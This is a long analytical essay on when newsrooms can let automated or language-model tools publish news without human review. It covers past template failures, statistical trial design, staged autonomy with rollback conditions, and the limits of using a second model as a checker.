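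Lede AI's software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a comeback, and filled in a matching template. Jay Allred, the company's co-founder, told On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that a person had written every word in its database and two more people had checked it. The placeholders, which many people blamed on a language model, came from bugs in code his small company had hurriedly written for Gannett. In some stories, the same code produced two opening paragraphs with the same information.

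The odd phrases had appeared earlier at Richland Source, a ten-person local newsroom in Ohio that Allred also runs and that had used the software for years. The interviewer found more than 140 articles there from 2023 with "close encounters of the athletic kind" or something similar. The phrase may be harmless in one story, but someone approving a template may not consider how it will read when repeated in 140.

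Richland Source still found the service useful. It had one full-time sports reporter for more than 20 high schools, so staff covered the main games and Lede AI wrote short reports on the others. An editor could call a coach and expand a report. The reports carried the byline "Otto Newsdesk", which linked to a page identifying it as an AI tool, and each came with a feedback form.

Gannett used nearly the same templates on a far larger scale, with new code that it evidently hadn't tested well enough. AP's reporters had spent months comparing drafts with press releases before AP published any story without a person reading it first.

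### Five conditions for publishing without a check

Each of the known failures points to a test that a newsroom could have run beforehand.

| Service | Source of the facts | Failure | Test that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP earnings | Analysts at Zacks | Netflix shares "down" 71% | Hold any story about a company that has just split its shares |
| NTB football | People recording live scores | Own-goal scorer named as winner, caught in testing | Check which team each goal counted for |
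| Quakebot | Unreviewed USGS alerts | 1925 earthquake reported as new | Reject any event not dated within the past hour |
| Gannett school sports | Scores, often entered by fans | Placeholders in place of mascots | Search the finished text for placeholders |
| Sacramento Bee bots | Automated quake and fire notices | A fire that didn't exist | Look for the fire in Cal Fire's own records |

Most of these tests are easy to write once somebody has thought of the problem. If people check the stories for a period first, the newsroom can find such problems before its readers do. Together, the cases suggest five conditions for publishing a class of stories without checking each one.

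1. The input is structured, and someone answers for its accuracy. Zacks and NTB's live-score service had people entering the data. The California bots relied on automated notices that their own publishers sometimes withdrew.
2. The software can make only a limited set of statements, and editors have read all of them. They also need to read many finished stories together, because repetition doesn't show in a single template.
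3. Automatic tests compare the data with other records and the finished text with the data. A story that fails goes to a person.
4. A single error does little harm. School sports and lower-division football meet this condition easily. Earnings stories meet it less well, since people trade on them, although the company's own announcement is available to anyone who wants to check.
5. The newsroom can correct an error quickly, and it withdraws a story when the source withdraws the data. The Bee removed the false fire but left up the false earthquakes.

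AP comes close to meeting all five conditions, though its stories can affect financial decisions. Quakebot's data failed the first condition, and Gannett's launch failed the third. Neither failure was due to the quality of the writing software, so a better model wouldn't have prevented them.

### What changes with a language model

If a newsroom gave a language model the same Zacks feed and asked for the same earnings story, the input would be just as reliable and the prose would probably be livelier. But the model could write that profits fell because of weak demand when the feed contains nothing about demand.

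The second condition is therefore lost, and stricter instructions only partly restore it. Even when Vectara told models to use only the text supplied, its detector flagged 3.3% of the best one's summaries. At AP's 3,700 stories a quarter, that rate would mean about 120 faulty ones. (Vectara's texts were longer and more varied than an earnings table, so the real number might be much lower.)

Testing also becomes harder when drafts include explanations or quotes. A program can confirm that every figure appears in the feed or follows from it by arithmetic, but it can't check explanations or quotes this way, so the newsroom needs a second model to judge them. The Washington Post's second model let invented quotes through.

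Replacing a template with a language model can also increase the harm an error does. At worst, a football template gets the score or the scorer wrong, but a language model could invent a quote in which a coach blames a teenage goalkeeper. A type of story that was low-risk with a template therefore isn't necessarily low-risk with a language model.

Of these conditions, the ability to correct errors carries over best to language models, because a newsroom can take down a story no matter what wrote it. Preventing the same error from recurring is harder, because nobody can delete a phrase from a language model as Allred did from his database.

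A newsroom could keep the second condition by using the model earlier in the process. The model could write 200 alternative sentences for an earnings report, editors could approve or reject each one, and ordinary template software could then fill in the numbers in the approved sentences. Readers would get more variety than Gannett's readers did, and editors would have seen all the wording before publication. For a story built from numbers, that seems better than letting the model write freely.

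By the same reasoning, market headlines are better suited to automatic publishing than translations. A headline announcing a central bank's interest rate needs one official number and has only a few possible wordings, so a template can produce it. A translation also has a reliable input if the original article is correct, but its wording can vary far more. Software can check that the names and numbers match, but it is much less reliable at detecting changes in meaning, such as when a suspect who "denied" something in English "regrets" it in Spanish. Consistent with this, AP has staff edit its AI translations before publication.

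### Which stories fail the conditions

"What if these had been arrest reports?" Allred asked, and said they could have done real harm. Arrest records are often structured, so a template could turn them into short stories without inventing anything. But a story that confused two people with the same name would accuse an innocent person. An accurate story could also become misleading if prosecutors later dropped the charge and the article stayed online, as the Bee's earthquake stories did.

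Accounts of court hearings are not safe to publish automatically. They depend on exact wording, since dropping one word from "not guilty" reverses its meaning, and a fair report of a trial has to include the defence. A list of hearing dates might be safe to automate.

The problem with health news is usually missing context. A summary could accurately report that a drug halved the risk of a disease but leave out that the risk fell from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. Some readers would change their treatment before they saw a correction.

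Elections are too broad to count as one story class. Official vote totals for a district are structured, and a program can check that the candidates' votes add up to the total, so a short results story from a template could meet the first three conditions. Declaring a winner before the count is complete requires judgment, and a later correction can't fully undo the damage from a wrong declaration. Summaries of party policy are even less suitable for automatic publishing. In TV2's quiz, for example, a partisan phrase got past the intern who was checking it.

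A template could easily write a death report, which can be as simple as a name, an age and a date. But a false report could reach the person's family before any correction, and a newsroom saves very little by skipping a phone call to confirm the death.

Earthquakes and wildfires are the hardest cases to decide. Their data suits a template, and people want the news within minutes. But a false fire report could send people out of their homes, and the notices such reports rely on are sometimes wrong. The Los Angeles Times and the Chronicle show that a person can check such a story in a few minutes, which seems an acceptable delay for the larger events. A report of a minor tremor that nobody felt could be published without that check, provided the post is removed when the USGS withdraws its notice.

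## What evidence would justify letting a tool publish by itself?

News organisations don't appear to have agreed on how reliable a tool must be before it can publish by itself. Most of their rules require a person to be involved every time, which leaves the question unanswered. Reisjå and Løvlie note that De-Lima-Santos and colleagues (2025) compared newsroom AI guidelines from 17 countries and found that almost all required constant human supervision. A common standard may also be hard to reach because newsrooms want different things from AI. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi found that its use at Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian reflected each organisation's funding, values and mission.

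The few outlets that already publish without review have written their own rules. About 30 news sites worldwide have AI agents at their core, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026). At one of them, Italy's Redazione Zero, AI verifiers can block an article, but the publisher, software developer Emilio Salmeri, doesn't read articles before they go out. The American site RuntimeWire holds a story if the evidence is thin or nobody can attribute a central fact. These rules determine which articles the software holds back, but a publisher also needs to know how many of the released articles are wrong.

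Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, wants newsrooms to build "a really strict evaluations culture", according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. By this he means working out what might go wrong, preventing it where possible and having a way to block it otherwise. The criteria below apply ordinary statistics to that idea. No industry body has endorsed them, and the limits in the examples are illustrative.

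### What to settle before the trial

A trial should cover one story class, defined as narrowly as "three-sentence summaries of our finished council stories, in English, shown under the headline." "AI summaries" is far too broad to test. The definition has to include the source of the facts, the language and where the text appears, because the result applies only to that combination, and a clean record on council meetings is poor evidence about court cases.

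Editors then write down what counts as a severe or a minor error, with examples. In a council summary, severe errors might include reversing the result of a vote, inventing a quote or naming the wrong councillor in a conflict of interest. A misspelled street name would usually be minor, but a wrong address in a story about a drugs raid would not. The list should also cover omissions, such as a summary that reports the approval of a housing project but leaves out that a court could still stop it. If editors decide this after seeing the drafts, they will be tempted to call an inconvenient error minor, and reclassifying a single error can change the result of a trial.

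The next decision is how many severe errors the newsroom will tolerate, which should depend on the harm they would do. A rough formula for one item is:

expected harm = rate × severity × reach

Expected harm per item is the rate multiplied by the severity and the reach. The rate is the share of items with a severe error, the severity is a score that editors give a typical severe error, and the reach is the number of people who see the item. For example, a football report might have a severe error one time in 200, a severity of 1 and 200 readers, which gives an expected harm of 1. A phone alert might have a severe error only one time in 10,000, but with a severity of 10 and 500,000 recipients, its expected harm is 500. The alert's expected harm is 500 times the football report's, even though its rate of severe errors is 50 times lower.

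The severity scores are only judgments, and harm to an individual doesn't grow steadily with the size of the audience. A false accusation read by 300 people can ruin someone's life if those people are her neighbours. It is therefore better to exclude some subjects than to score them. Kahn reports that Redazione Zero's charter bans all crime and court reporting, medical advice, information on drug doses and anything that would identify a child.

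Editors can judge the limit more easily if it is converted into errors per year. A newspaper that publishes 20 summaries a day publishes 7,300 a year, so a limit of one severe error in 1,000 would allow about seven. An editor who finds seven unacceptable should lower the limit before the trial starts. Managers also have to agree not to launch a tool that fails, because The Washington Post released its podcast even though most scripts had failed the paper's own tests.

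### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the tool receives the same material it would in service, at the same time and in the same condition. A newsroom could also run the tool on 3,000 old stories in an afternoon, which is a good way to find obvious faults but gives weaker evidence. Those stories may have been in the model's training data, and an archive usually holds the final, corrected version, whereas live stories change after publication, arrive with paragraphs missing and sometimes fail to load.

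The newsroom has to keep the model, its instructions and any automatic checks the same throughout the test. If it changes one of them, it is testing a different tool and should start the count again.

Reviewers check each item against its source without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote it. Someone first removes the bylines and AI labels and mixes in items that people wrote. Reviewers who know which texts the tool wrote may trust them too much or search them harder, and either would distort the result. If 1% of both kinds of text contained an error, and reviewers found 90% of the errors in the AI texts but only 60% of those in the human texts, the measured error rate would be 0.9% for the tool and 0.6% for people, making the tool look 50% worse even though the true rates were equal.

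Reviewers notice omissions more easily if they read the source and note its main points before opening the summary. Two reviewers should check at least some items separately, so the newsroom can see how often they disagree about what is an error.

A newsroom can also use a shadow run to test its reviewers safely, by planting errors in some of the items and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so they should resemble the plausible errors that models make, such as attributing a quote from the right meeting to the wrong person.

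### How many clean items are enough?

A short run without errors is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. If a tool makes a severe error in a share p of its items, and the errors are independent, the chance of n items in a row without a severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that makes one severe error in 1,000 items has a 90% chance of producing 100 items without one, but a tool that makes one in 100 still has a 37% chance.

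The usual approach is to make the trial long enough that a tool with a severe error rate exactly at the limit, p, would have only a 5% chance of passing. Passing means producing n items with no severe error, so n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By the same calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate after n items with no severe error is about 3/n.

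To support a claim that a tool makes fewer than one severe error in 1,000 items, reviewers need to check about 3,000 items and find no severe errors, which takes 150 days at 20 items a day. If they find any, they need to check more items.

| Severe errors found | Items needed for a claim of under 1 in 1,000 | Days at 20 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 237 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 315 |
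| 3 | 7,750 | 388 |

The newsroom has to choose a row in advance. If it plans for 3,000 items, finds one error and only then extends the trial to 4,740, a tool exactly at the limit has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Starting again after each failure is worse, because such a tool would have a 40% chance of getting through 3,000 items without an error at least once in ten attempts. Small changes to the prompt between attempts don't fix this unless they make the tool better.

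Requiring a trial with no severe errors also rejects many good tools. A tool that averages one severe error per 3,000 items has a third of the allowed error rate, but only a 37% chance of completing a 3,000-item trial without one. It would have a 74% chance of passing a trial of 7,750 items that allows up to three severe errors, while a tool at the limit would be no more likely to pass than in the shorter trial. The longer trial is worth running if a newsroom has reason to think its tool is good but not perfect.

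These figures assume that reviewers find every severe error. If they find only 80%, a clean run has to be 3,750 items long (3,000/0.8). The 80% is also an estimate. If it came from a test in which reviewers found 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 71%, and a cautious newsroom would want about 4,200 clean items.

The rule of three also applies to time. To show that a tool makes fewer than one severe error a year, a newsroom needs about three years without one. Publishing more items a day doesn't shorten the wait, because the limit per item gets stricter as the number of items rises. At 20 items a day, one error a year is one in 7,300, and supporting that rate takes 21,900 items without a severe error, or three years of output. Few newsrooms would run a trial that long, so an editor who can't accept more than one severe error a year should keep the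 human check.

The time required is another reason smaller newsrooms may never collect this evidence. If a careful check takes ten minutes, reviewing 3,000 items takes 500 hours. If automatic publishing then saved an editor two minutes per item, a newsroom with 20 items a day would need about two years to recover that time. A publisher with 200 items a day would recover it in 75 days, and could finish the trial in 15. Automatic publishing therefore suits large groups better, unless small newsrooms that use the same tool for the same kind of story pool their results.

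Pooled results can hide a weakness in one subject or language, so the newsroom should report failures separately for each. For example, three of the four publicised failures of VG's experimental app involved Sweden. If a test of 2,700 English and 300 Spanish summaries found no errors, the Spanish results would support only a claim of under one error in 100. The newsroom could allow automatic publishing in English, with the slightly weaker bound of one error in 900, and keep reviewing the Spanish summaries.

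When a newsroom compares a tool's error rates across many subjects, a few will look bad by chance. One error in 50 stories about schools is a good reason to check more of them, but it doesn't prove that the tool is worse on that subject.

### When errors come in clusters

The rule of three treats each item as an independent test. But errors in automated news often share a cause, such as a broken data feed, so a large number of items can provide much less evidence than it seems to.

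A tool could make no errors on most days but get all 20 items wrong on one day in 200, when its feed fails. Its average error rate would be one in 200, five times the limit of one in 1,000. If those errors were scattered at random, the chance of getting all 3,000 items right in a 150-day trial would be about one in three million. Because they all fall on a few days, the trial has a 47% chance of including no bad day, in which case the tool passes.

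For a fault like that, the newsroom should count days instead of items. By the rule of three, 150 clean days show only that fewer than 2% of days are bad, which still allows up to about seven bad days a year.

Milder clustering also weakens the evidence. Statisticians divide the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each cluster and r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With 20 items a day and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 3,000 items provide about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate rises from one in 1,000 to nearly three in 1,000. A newsroom can't estimate r from a trial with no errors, so it has to assume a value or estimate it from earlier tests.

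A longer trial helps only if it includes the conditions that cause errors. AP's earnings software wrote thousands of ordinary stories before it reported a Netflix share split as a huge fall in the share price. A newsroom can create such conditions deliberately by giving the tool an empty article, a corrected version of an earlier story, or a story about two people with the same name. The results shouldn't count toward the error rate, because these cases are much rarer in normal use. But a tool that invents a summary of an empty article isn't ready to publish by itself, even if its previous 3,000 items had no errors.

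### An absolute limit or a human benchmark?

So far the tool has had to meet an absolute limit. The alternative is to require it to do no worse than people doing the same work.

The best argument for a human benchmark is that newspapers have always published errors. In one large survey of American newspaper stories, sources found factual errors in 48% of them. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, blocking it with an absolute error limit leaves readers with more errors. Comparing the tool with people also means the newsroom doesn't have to pick a number with no obvious basis.

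It needs much more data, though. No trial can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so the newsroom has to choose a margin, the largest difference it would still accept. Suppose people and the tool both make errors in 1% of items, and the margin is half a percentage point. The number of items needed on each side is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 6,200

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a tool that is really half a point worse to 2.5% (in a one-sided test). The 0.84 gives a tool that is as good as people an 80% chance of passing (80% power). At 20 items a day, collecting the tool's items alone would take 310 days. If people need three to five minutes to write each summary, as at Bergens Tidende, writing 6,200 of them would take between 310 and 517 hours, before any review.

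When errors are rare, comparing the two sides takes an impractical number of items. If both made severe errors in one item in 1,000, and the margin were half that rate, each side would need about 63,000 items. Testing against the absolute limit takes 3,000 because checking one error rate is simpler than comparing two.

Automatic publishing removes the editor, so the fair comparison is between unreviewed AI text and human text after its normal edit. A newsroom where editors already review AI drafts should compare the tool alone with the tool plus an editor, because it would be giving up that review. For a lower-division football match that nobody would otherwise cover, there is no human error rate for the tool to meet.

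A tool that is no worse than people per story can still do more harm in total if it publishes more stories. When AP automated its earnings reports, the number rose from about 300 a quarter to 3,700. If 1% had contained an error before and after the change, the number of faulty stories would have risen from three to 37. Comparing each new version of a tool only with the last can also gradually lower the standard. If each version is allowed to be half a point worse than the one before, the tool could be 2.5 points worse after five versions. The newsroom can prevent this by comparing every version with the original human work.

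For most newsrooms, it makes sense to set an absolute limit for severe errors and a human benchmark for minor ones. Severe errors are too rare to compare, and a person falsely accused in a story is no better off because reporters make the same mistake equally often. Minor errors are common enough for a practical comparison. If the tool and the reporters each made them in 5% of items and the newsroom accepted a difference of two percentage points, it would need to check about 1,900 items from each. That is a lot of work, but a large publisher could do it in a few weeks.

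### Business Insider's AI News Desk

In December 2025, Business Insider started a month-long pilot in which a customised version of ChatGPT drafted short news stories from a piece of news and a selection of stories from the site's archive. An editor edited every draft. The site planned to publish a few of these stories a day under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". Roush (2025), in *Business Insider launching AI pilot for "quick news stories"*, published editor-in-chief Jamie Heller's memo announcing the project.

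A week later Tani reported that the site had published fewer than a dozen stories and that one included a minor correction. If there were 11 stories, the correction rate is 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 41%, so the tool could be excellent or terrible. No severe errors were reported, but 11 stories without one show only that the rate of severe errors is probably below 24%.

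Completing the pilot wouldn't have settled whether the tool should publish by itself. At three stories a day for 30 days, a perfect record would cover 90 stories and support a claim of fewer than one severe error per 30 stories. The stories also belonged to different classes, since TheWrap reported that they included obituaries of chief executives, political briefs and the latest Powerball jackpot. A template could handle the jackpot, but a false report of a death would be among the most severe errors. Heller said the site chose stories to which more reporting wouldn't "add a ton of value", which is a good reason to save a reporter's time but doesn't measure the risk of publishing without review.

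The correction rate also depends on both the tool and its editor. If the editor caught half of the errors, the drafts contained twice as many as the published stories. Business Insider could have measured how many errors the editor caught by saving each draft before the edit and counting the factual changes, at almost no extra cost.

According to Heller's memo, the company wanted to learn how to improve the tool, how different teams might use it and whether it would free staff for more distinctive journalism. The memo doesn't list an error rate among these goals. That isn't a fault in itself, because the memo doesn't propose removing the editor and a small pilot can answer the questions it lists. But such a pilot can't support a decision to publish without review.

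Business Insider doesn't seem to have published any results from the pilot. In January 2026 it promoted Emma Cosgrove, one of three people Heller had thanked for leading the pilot, to editorial director of AI innovation (Roush, 2026, *Cosgrove named BI's editorial director of AI innovation*). By July, the company said original stories made up more than 80% of its output, up from about 40% in 2024 (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider bets against aggregation*). The AI News Desk's quick stories start from news that is already out, so this strategy may leave less room for them. Neither the promotion nor the strategy shows how accurate the drafts were.

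### The tools Norwegian newsrooms shelved

The Norwegian newsrooms in Reisjå and Løvlie's study tested several tools that would have answered the public directly, and dropped most of them before the September 2025 election. In January that year, TV2, VG and Dagbladet all planned chatbots to answer voters' questions. They had reason to be confident, because during the American presidential election two months earlier, VG's chatbot had answered about 100,000 questions and TV2's about 70,000.

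The Norwegian versions weren't accurate enough in testing. VG's AI manager thought this was because Norway has many more parties than the United States (22 ran in the election) and because readers ask more detailed questions about their own country's politics. Heavy use of a similar chatbot for American politics was therefore a poor guide to how accurate one would be on Norwegian politics, and the two belong to different story classes even if the software is the same.

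The broadcasters NRK and TV2 also hired outside companies to develop software that would check politicians' claims during live debates. NRK first wanted to show the results to viewers, then considered using the software only to help its presenters, and found that it wasn't good enough for that either. The main problem was choosing which claims to check. NRK's AI manager said a debate might contain 300 claims, of which perhaps three were worth checking. TV2's manager said its version "was simply not good enough for us to use it for anything".

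An ordinary accuracy test could have missed this problem. A program that checked all 300 claims in a debate and was right about 99% of them would do well on such a test, but it would also produce three wrong verdicts, as many as there were claims that journalists considered worth checking. For a tool like this, checking a claim that isn't worth checking has to count as an error.

The newsrooms don't seem to have set numerical limits in advance. TV2's manager came closest when he said that "two or three errors in every news story" would not be acceptable, which is a loose standard. Dropping the chatbots was also easier because readers in user tests showed little interest in them. The decision would have been harder if the tests had found keen readers and mediocre accuracy, and a written limit is most useful in that situation.

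Still, unlike the Post, these managers stopped a launch because of a disappointing test, even though they had said in January that AI would play a crucial role in their coverage. After the election, Dagbladet's manager said his newsroom had been a little afraid of building services that would "trifle with democracy".

### Page views, time saved and benchmark scores

Newsrooms more often publish figures on how popular or efficient their AI tools are. Chris Quinn, the Cleveland editor, told The Spokesman-Review that a tool for turning his reporters' podcasts into articles had brought in more than 10 million page views in a year. Dagbladet's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that its tool for drafting stories from other outlets' reporting has often produced the day's most-read articles.

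Page views don't measure accuracy, because readers usually can't tell when a summary is wrong. Errors also do more harm when more people read them. If one page view in 1,000 were of an article with a severe error, 10 million page views would include 10,000 views of such articles.

Time saved can be misleading in a similar way. An editor who starts skimming AI drafts saves more time but catches fewer errors, so a rise in time saved could mean that review is getting worse. A newsroom that reports hours saved should also report the catch rate for the same period.

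General benchmark scores are useful for choosing which models to try, but they can't replace a shadow run because they measure a model on someone else's tasks, without the newsroom's instructions, data feeds or automatic checks. Vectara's test also showed that a higher reasoning score doesn't guarantee a more faithful summary.

### When a second model can act as judge

Checking thousands of items is slow, and another language model can help if people have first measured how well it checks stories of the same class. Otherwise, the newsroom risks replacing one unmeasured error rate with another.

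Suppose a judge flags 90% of items with severe errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In a run of 3,000 items with three severe errors, it would flag about 153, of which fewer than three would have severe errors. A newsroom that counted flags would conclude that 5% of its items had severe errors, 50 times the real figure. If people read the flagged items instead, they would check only about one item in 20, which would cut review time from 500 hours to about 25.

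The drawback is that reviewers never see the errors the judge misses. If the judge flags 90% of severe errors and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the process finds only 72%, and a clean run has to be about 4,170 items instead of 3,000. That is still far less work than having people check every item. But the newsroom needs evidence for the 90%, and finding 90 of 100 planted errors would be compatible with a true rate as low as 82%. People should also read a random sample of the items the judge passed, in case it misses a type of error that nobody thought to plant.

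A model used as a judge can check a quote in a summary against the article, though simple software can often do this even more reliably. The judge is less dependable on tone, emphasis and omissions, where human reviewers also disagree. It should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the draft, because the same model may repeat its misreading of a source when it checks the draft. Even then, two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

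The same caution applies to using a model to decide what gets published. Moj Kraj, a Croatian local news project, produces about 100 drafts a day and publishes only the 20 or 30 that pass automatic checks for neutrality and quality of writing, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site. A high rejection rate doesn't show that the published items are accurate. If five of 100 drafts contained a severe error and the checks rejected 75 drafts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, about 5% of the remaining 25 would still contain one. To find out whether the checks work, people would have to review random samples of both the published and the rejected drafts.

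## How can autonomy be extended in stages and taken back?

A tool that passes a shadow run has handled a few thousand items well under one set of conditions. Those conditions will change once the tool is in use, so a newsroom should hand over control gradually and decide beforehand when to take it back.

AP moved its earnings stories from full review to spot checks in about three months. Norwegian newsrooms increased human review after a public mistake. In September 2023, VG published an AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. He had only posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on an essay by Trattner. VG's sports editor apologised. Norwegian newsrooms kept their AI summaries but began having a person check them before publication. A newsroom that already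 has written conditions for restoring human review doesn't have to invent them in a crisis.

### Four stages for article summaries

Suppose a publisher produces 300 summaries of its own articles a day and accepts at most one severe error per 1,000 summaries. Its editors class 200 of the 300 as low-risk because the articles contain no crime, court, health or election news and mention no deaths or children. No industry body prescribes the stages below, and the numbers are illustrative.

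| Stage | Entry condition | Owner | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review: an editor approves every summary | The tool has passed a shadow run on this story class | Editor on duty | Five severe errors in a week's drafts send the tool back to a shadow run |
| Timed veto: low-risk summaries go out after ten minutes unless an editor stops them | 3,000 low-risk drafts in a row had no severe error before editing | Editor on duty | One published severe error, or four that editors stop in a week, restores full review |
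| Audited release: low-risk summaries go out at once, and staff check a random 5% afterwards | 3,000 more low-risk drafts had no severe error, counting any that editors stopped | Head of standards | One severe error, whoever finds it, restores full review |
| Wider release: new subjects, languages or places, such as phone alerts | Each addition has passed its own shadow run, and audited release has gone 90 days without a severe error | Editor-in-chief | A severe error restores full review for that addition, and for everything else that could share the cause |

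A tool exactly at the limit would set off either of the weekly alarms in only five or six weeks out of 100, so an alarm is a good reason to suspect something has changed.

The entry conditions count errors in drafts, because the next stage removes some of the human checking. If editors stopped three severe errors during the timed veto, readers saw none of them but would have seen all three under audited release. The newsroom therefore has to save each draft as the tool wrote it.

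The timed veto is already a form of automatic publishing, since nobody has to approve an item, and an editor who doesn't object may just have been busy. If 20 summaries arrive within ten minutes, she has 30 seconds for each. The software could pause the countdown whenever more than five items are waiting or no editor is on shift. It should also record which items she opened. If she opens only half, the newsroom is publishing the other half unchecked, before it has started auditing.

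Audited release produces evidence slowly. At ten checks a day, 90 days without a severe error cover 900 items, enough to support a claim of fewer than one severe error in 300. Checking 3,000 items would take 300 days. The 90 days therefore mainly test whether the tool keeps working as the news agenda changes, and each new subject still needs its own shadow run.

The head of standards is responsible for audited release because the people who built a product want it launched, as the Washington Post's podcast showed. Any one editor on duty should be able to move the tool back a stage, but moving it forward should require two people.

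A newsroom doesn't have to move through every stage. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi found that Reuters and the BBC still require full review. According to a profile from OpenAI, VG journalists also check everything the paper's Buddy Reader tool suggests, such as explanations of difficult words, before publication.

### What an automatic checker adds

VG's main newspaper operation uses a checker to help its journalists rather than replace them. One model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the paper's roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. Trattner reports that in October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Trattner describes the principle as putting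 the cheapest checker first and the people responsible for the story last.

To see how little that rate reveals about errors, consider two newsrooms that each produce 600 drafts, of which a checker rejects 100.

- In one, 30 drafts are bad. The checker rejects 27 of them, along with 73 good ones. Three bad drafts are left among the 500 it accepts, or 0.6%.
- In the other, 180 drafts are bad. The checker rejects 90 of them and ten good ones. Ninety bad drafts are left among the 500, or 18%.

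Both newsrooms would report rejecting one in six drafts, and only samples of the accepted and rejected drafts would show how the newsrooms differ.

A checker is also less useful if it misses the same errors as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had made the models. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

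Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using a checker from another company didn't help much, because leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as three models from Google did.

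The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.56. If two checkers each missed 10% of bad drafts and their errors were independent, 1% of bad drafts would get past both, but with a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a news summary, so the correlation for news could be higher or lower, but a publisher can't assume that multiplying the two miss rates gives the right figure.

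Even a different type of software may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that both erred on the same cases, possibly because human raters also disagreed about some of them. Hossain and colleagues had more success pairing a leading model with a small, freely available one, because the two models' errors were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so they would raise many false alarms.

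For names, figures and quotes, pairing a language model with ordinary software works better than pairing it with a second model, because the software doesn't interpret the text.

Asking a model to check its own work can help with simple errors. Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in Røros, Norway, found that its model repeatedly added quotes when summarising meeting minutes that contained none. The paper's editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, reports in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that an extra step in which the model checked the quotes in its own answer reduced the problem, though she gives no figures.

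### Sending uncertain items to a person

A checker can also score drafts instead of accepting or rejecting them. With selective release, the newsroom sets a threshold, publishes the drafts that score above it and sends the others to an editor. The score could be the checker's confidence or a measure of how closely several drafts of the same summary agree.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows how well selecting answers by confidence can work when the scores are good. The model answered 1,218 test questions and got 89 wrong (7.3%). Among the 975 answers it was most confident about, 25 were wrong (2.6%). The other 243 contained 64 errors, more than one in four, so a person reviewing only that fifth of the output would have seen most of the errors. The 427 most confident answers had no errors, though by the rule of three that supports only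 an error rate below 0.7%.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well their scores identify their own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases of auditing hospital records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For software and clinicians together to reach 76% reliability, the clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At those rates, a newsroom producing 200 items a day would have to review 78 with GPT-5.4 and 59 with Sonnet 5. A newspaper would require much higher reliability than 76%, and the ranking could differ for news, but a publisher choosing a model for selective release should compare review loads as well as error rates.

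Chatrath and colleagues also choose the threshold on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on a new set. Otherwise, a threshold can look good only because it happens to fit the errors in the first set.

### A rule for setting the threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a formula for choosing a threshold that keeps average harm below a limit. The newsroom collects n test items, scores them and has people mark the errors. It then works out the loss for each item at each possible threshold. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 if the tool would have published an item with a severe error and 0 otherwise, including when the item goes to an editor. The newsroom chooses the least strict threshold at which

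(n/(n + 1)) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ limit

B is the largest possible loss for one item, which here is 1. The B/(n + 1) term allows for the next item having that loss, and it shrinks as the test gets larger. If no threshold meets the condition, the newsroom publishes nothing automatically.

Suppose people have checked 2,999 test summaries and found a severe error in 12 of them, and the limit is one in 1,000. If the loss is 1 for a summary released with a severe error and 0 otherwise, the left side of the formula is the number of such summaries plus one, divided by 3,000.

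| Lowest score released | Summaries released | Severe errors released | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2,700 | 8 | 0.0030 |
| 0.90 | 2,250 | 5 | 0.0020 |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 2 | 0.0010 |
| 0.98 | 900 | 1 | 0.0007 |

The newsroom would choose 0.95, the least strict threshold that meets the limit, and send about half of its summaries to editors.

The rule limits errors per item handled, not per item published, because items sent to an editor count in the total with a loss of zero. At a threshold of 0.95, the tool released two severe errors in 1,500 published summaries, or 1.3 per 1,000, which is above the limit the newsroom thought it had set. If the threshold let through only a tenth of the items, the same limit would allow one severe error in every 100 published.

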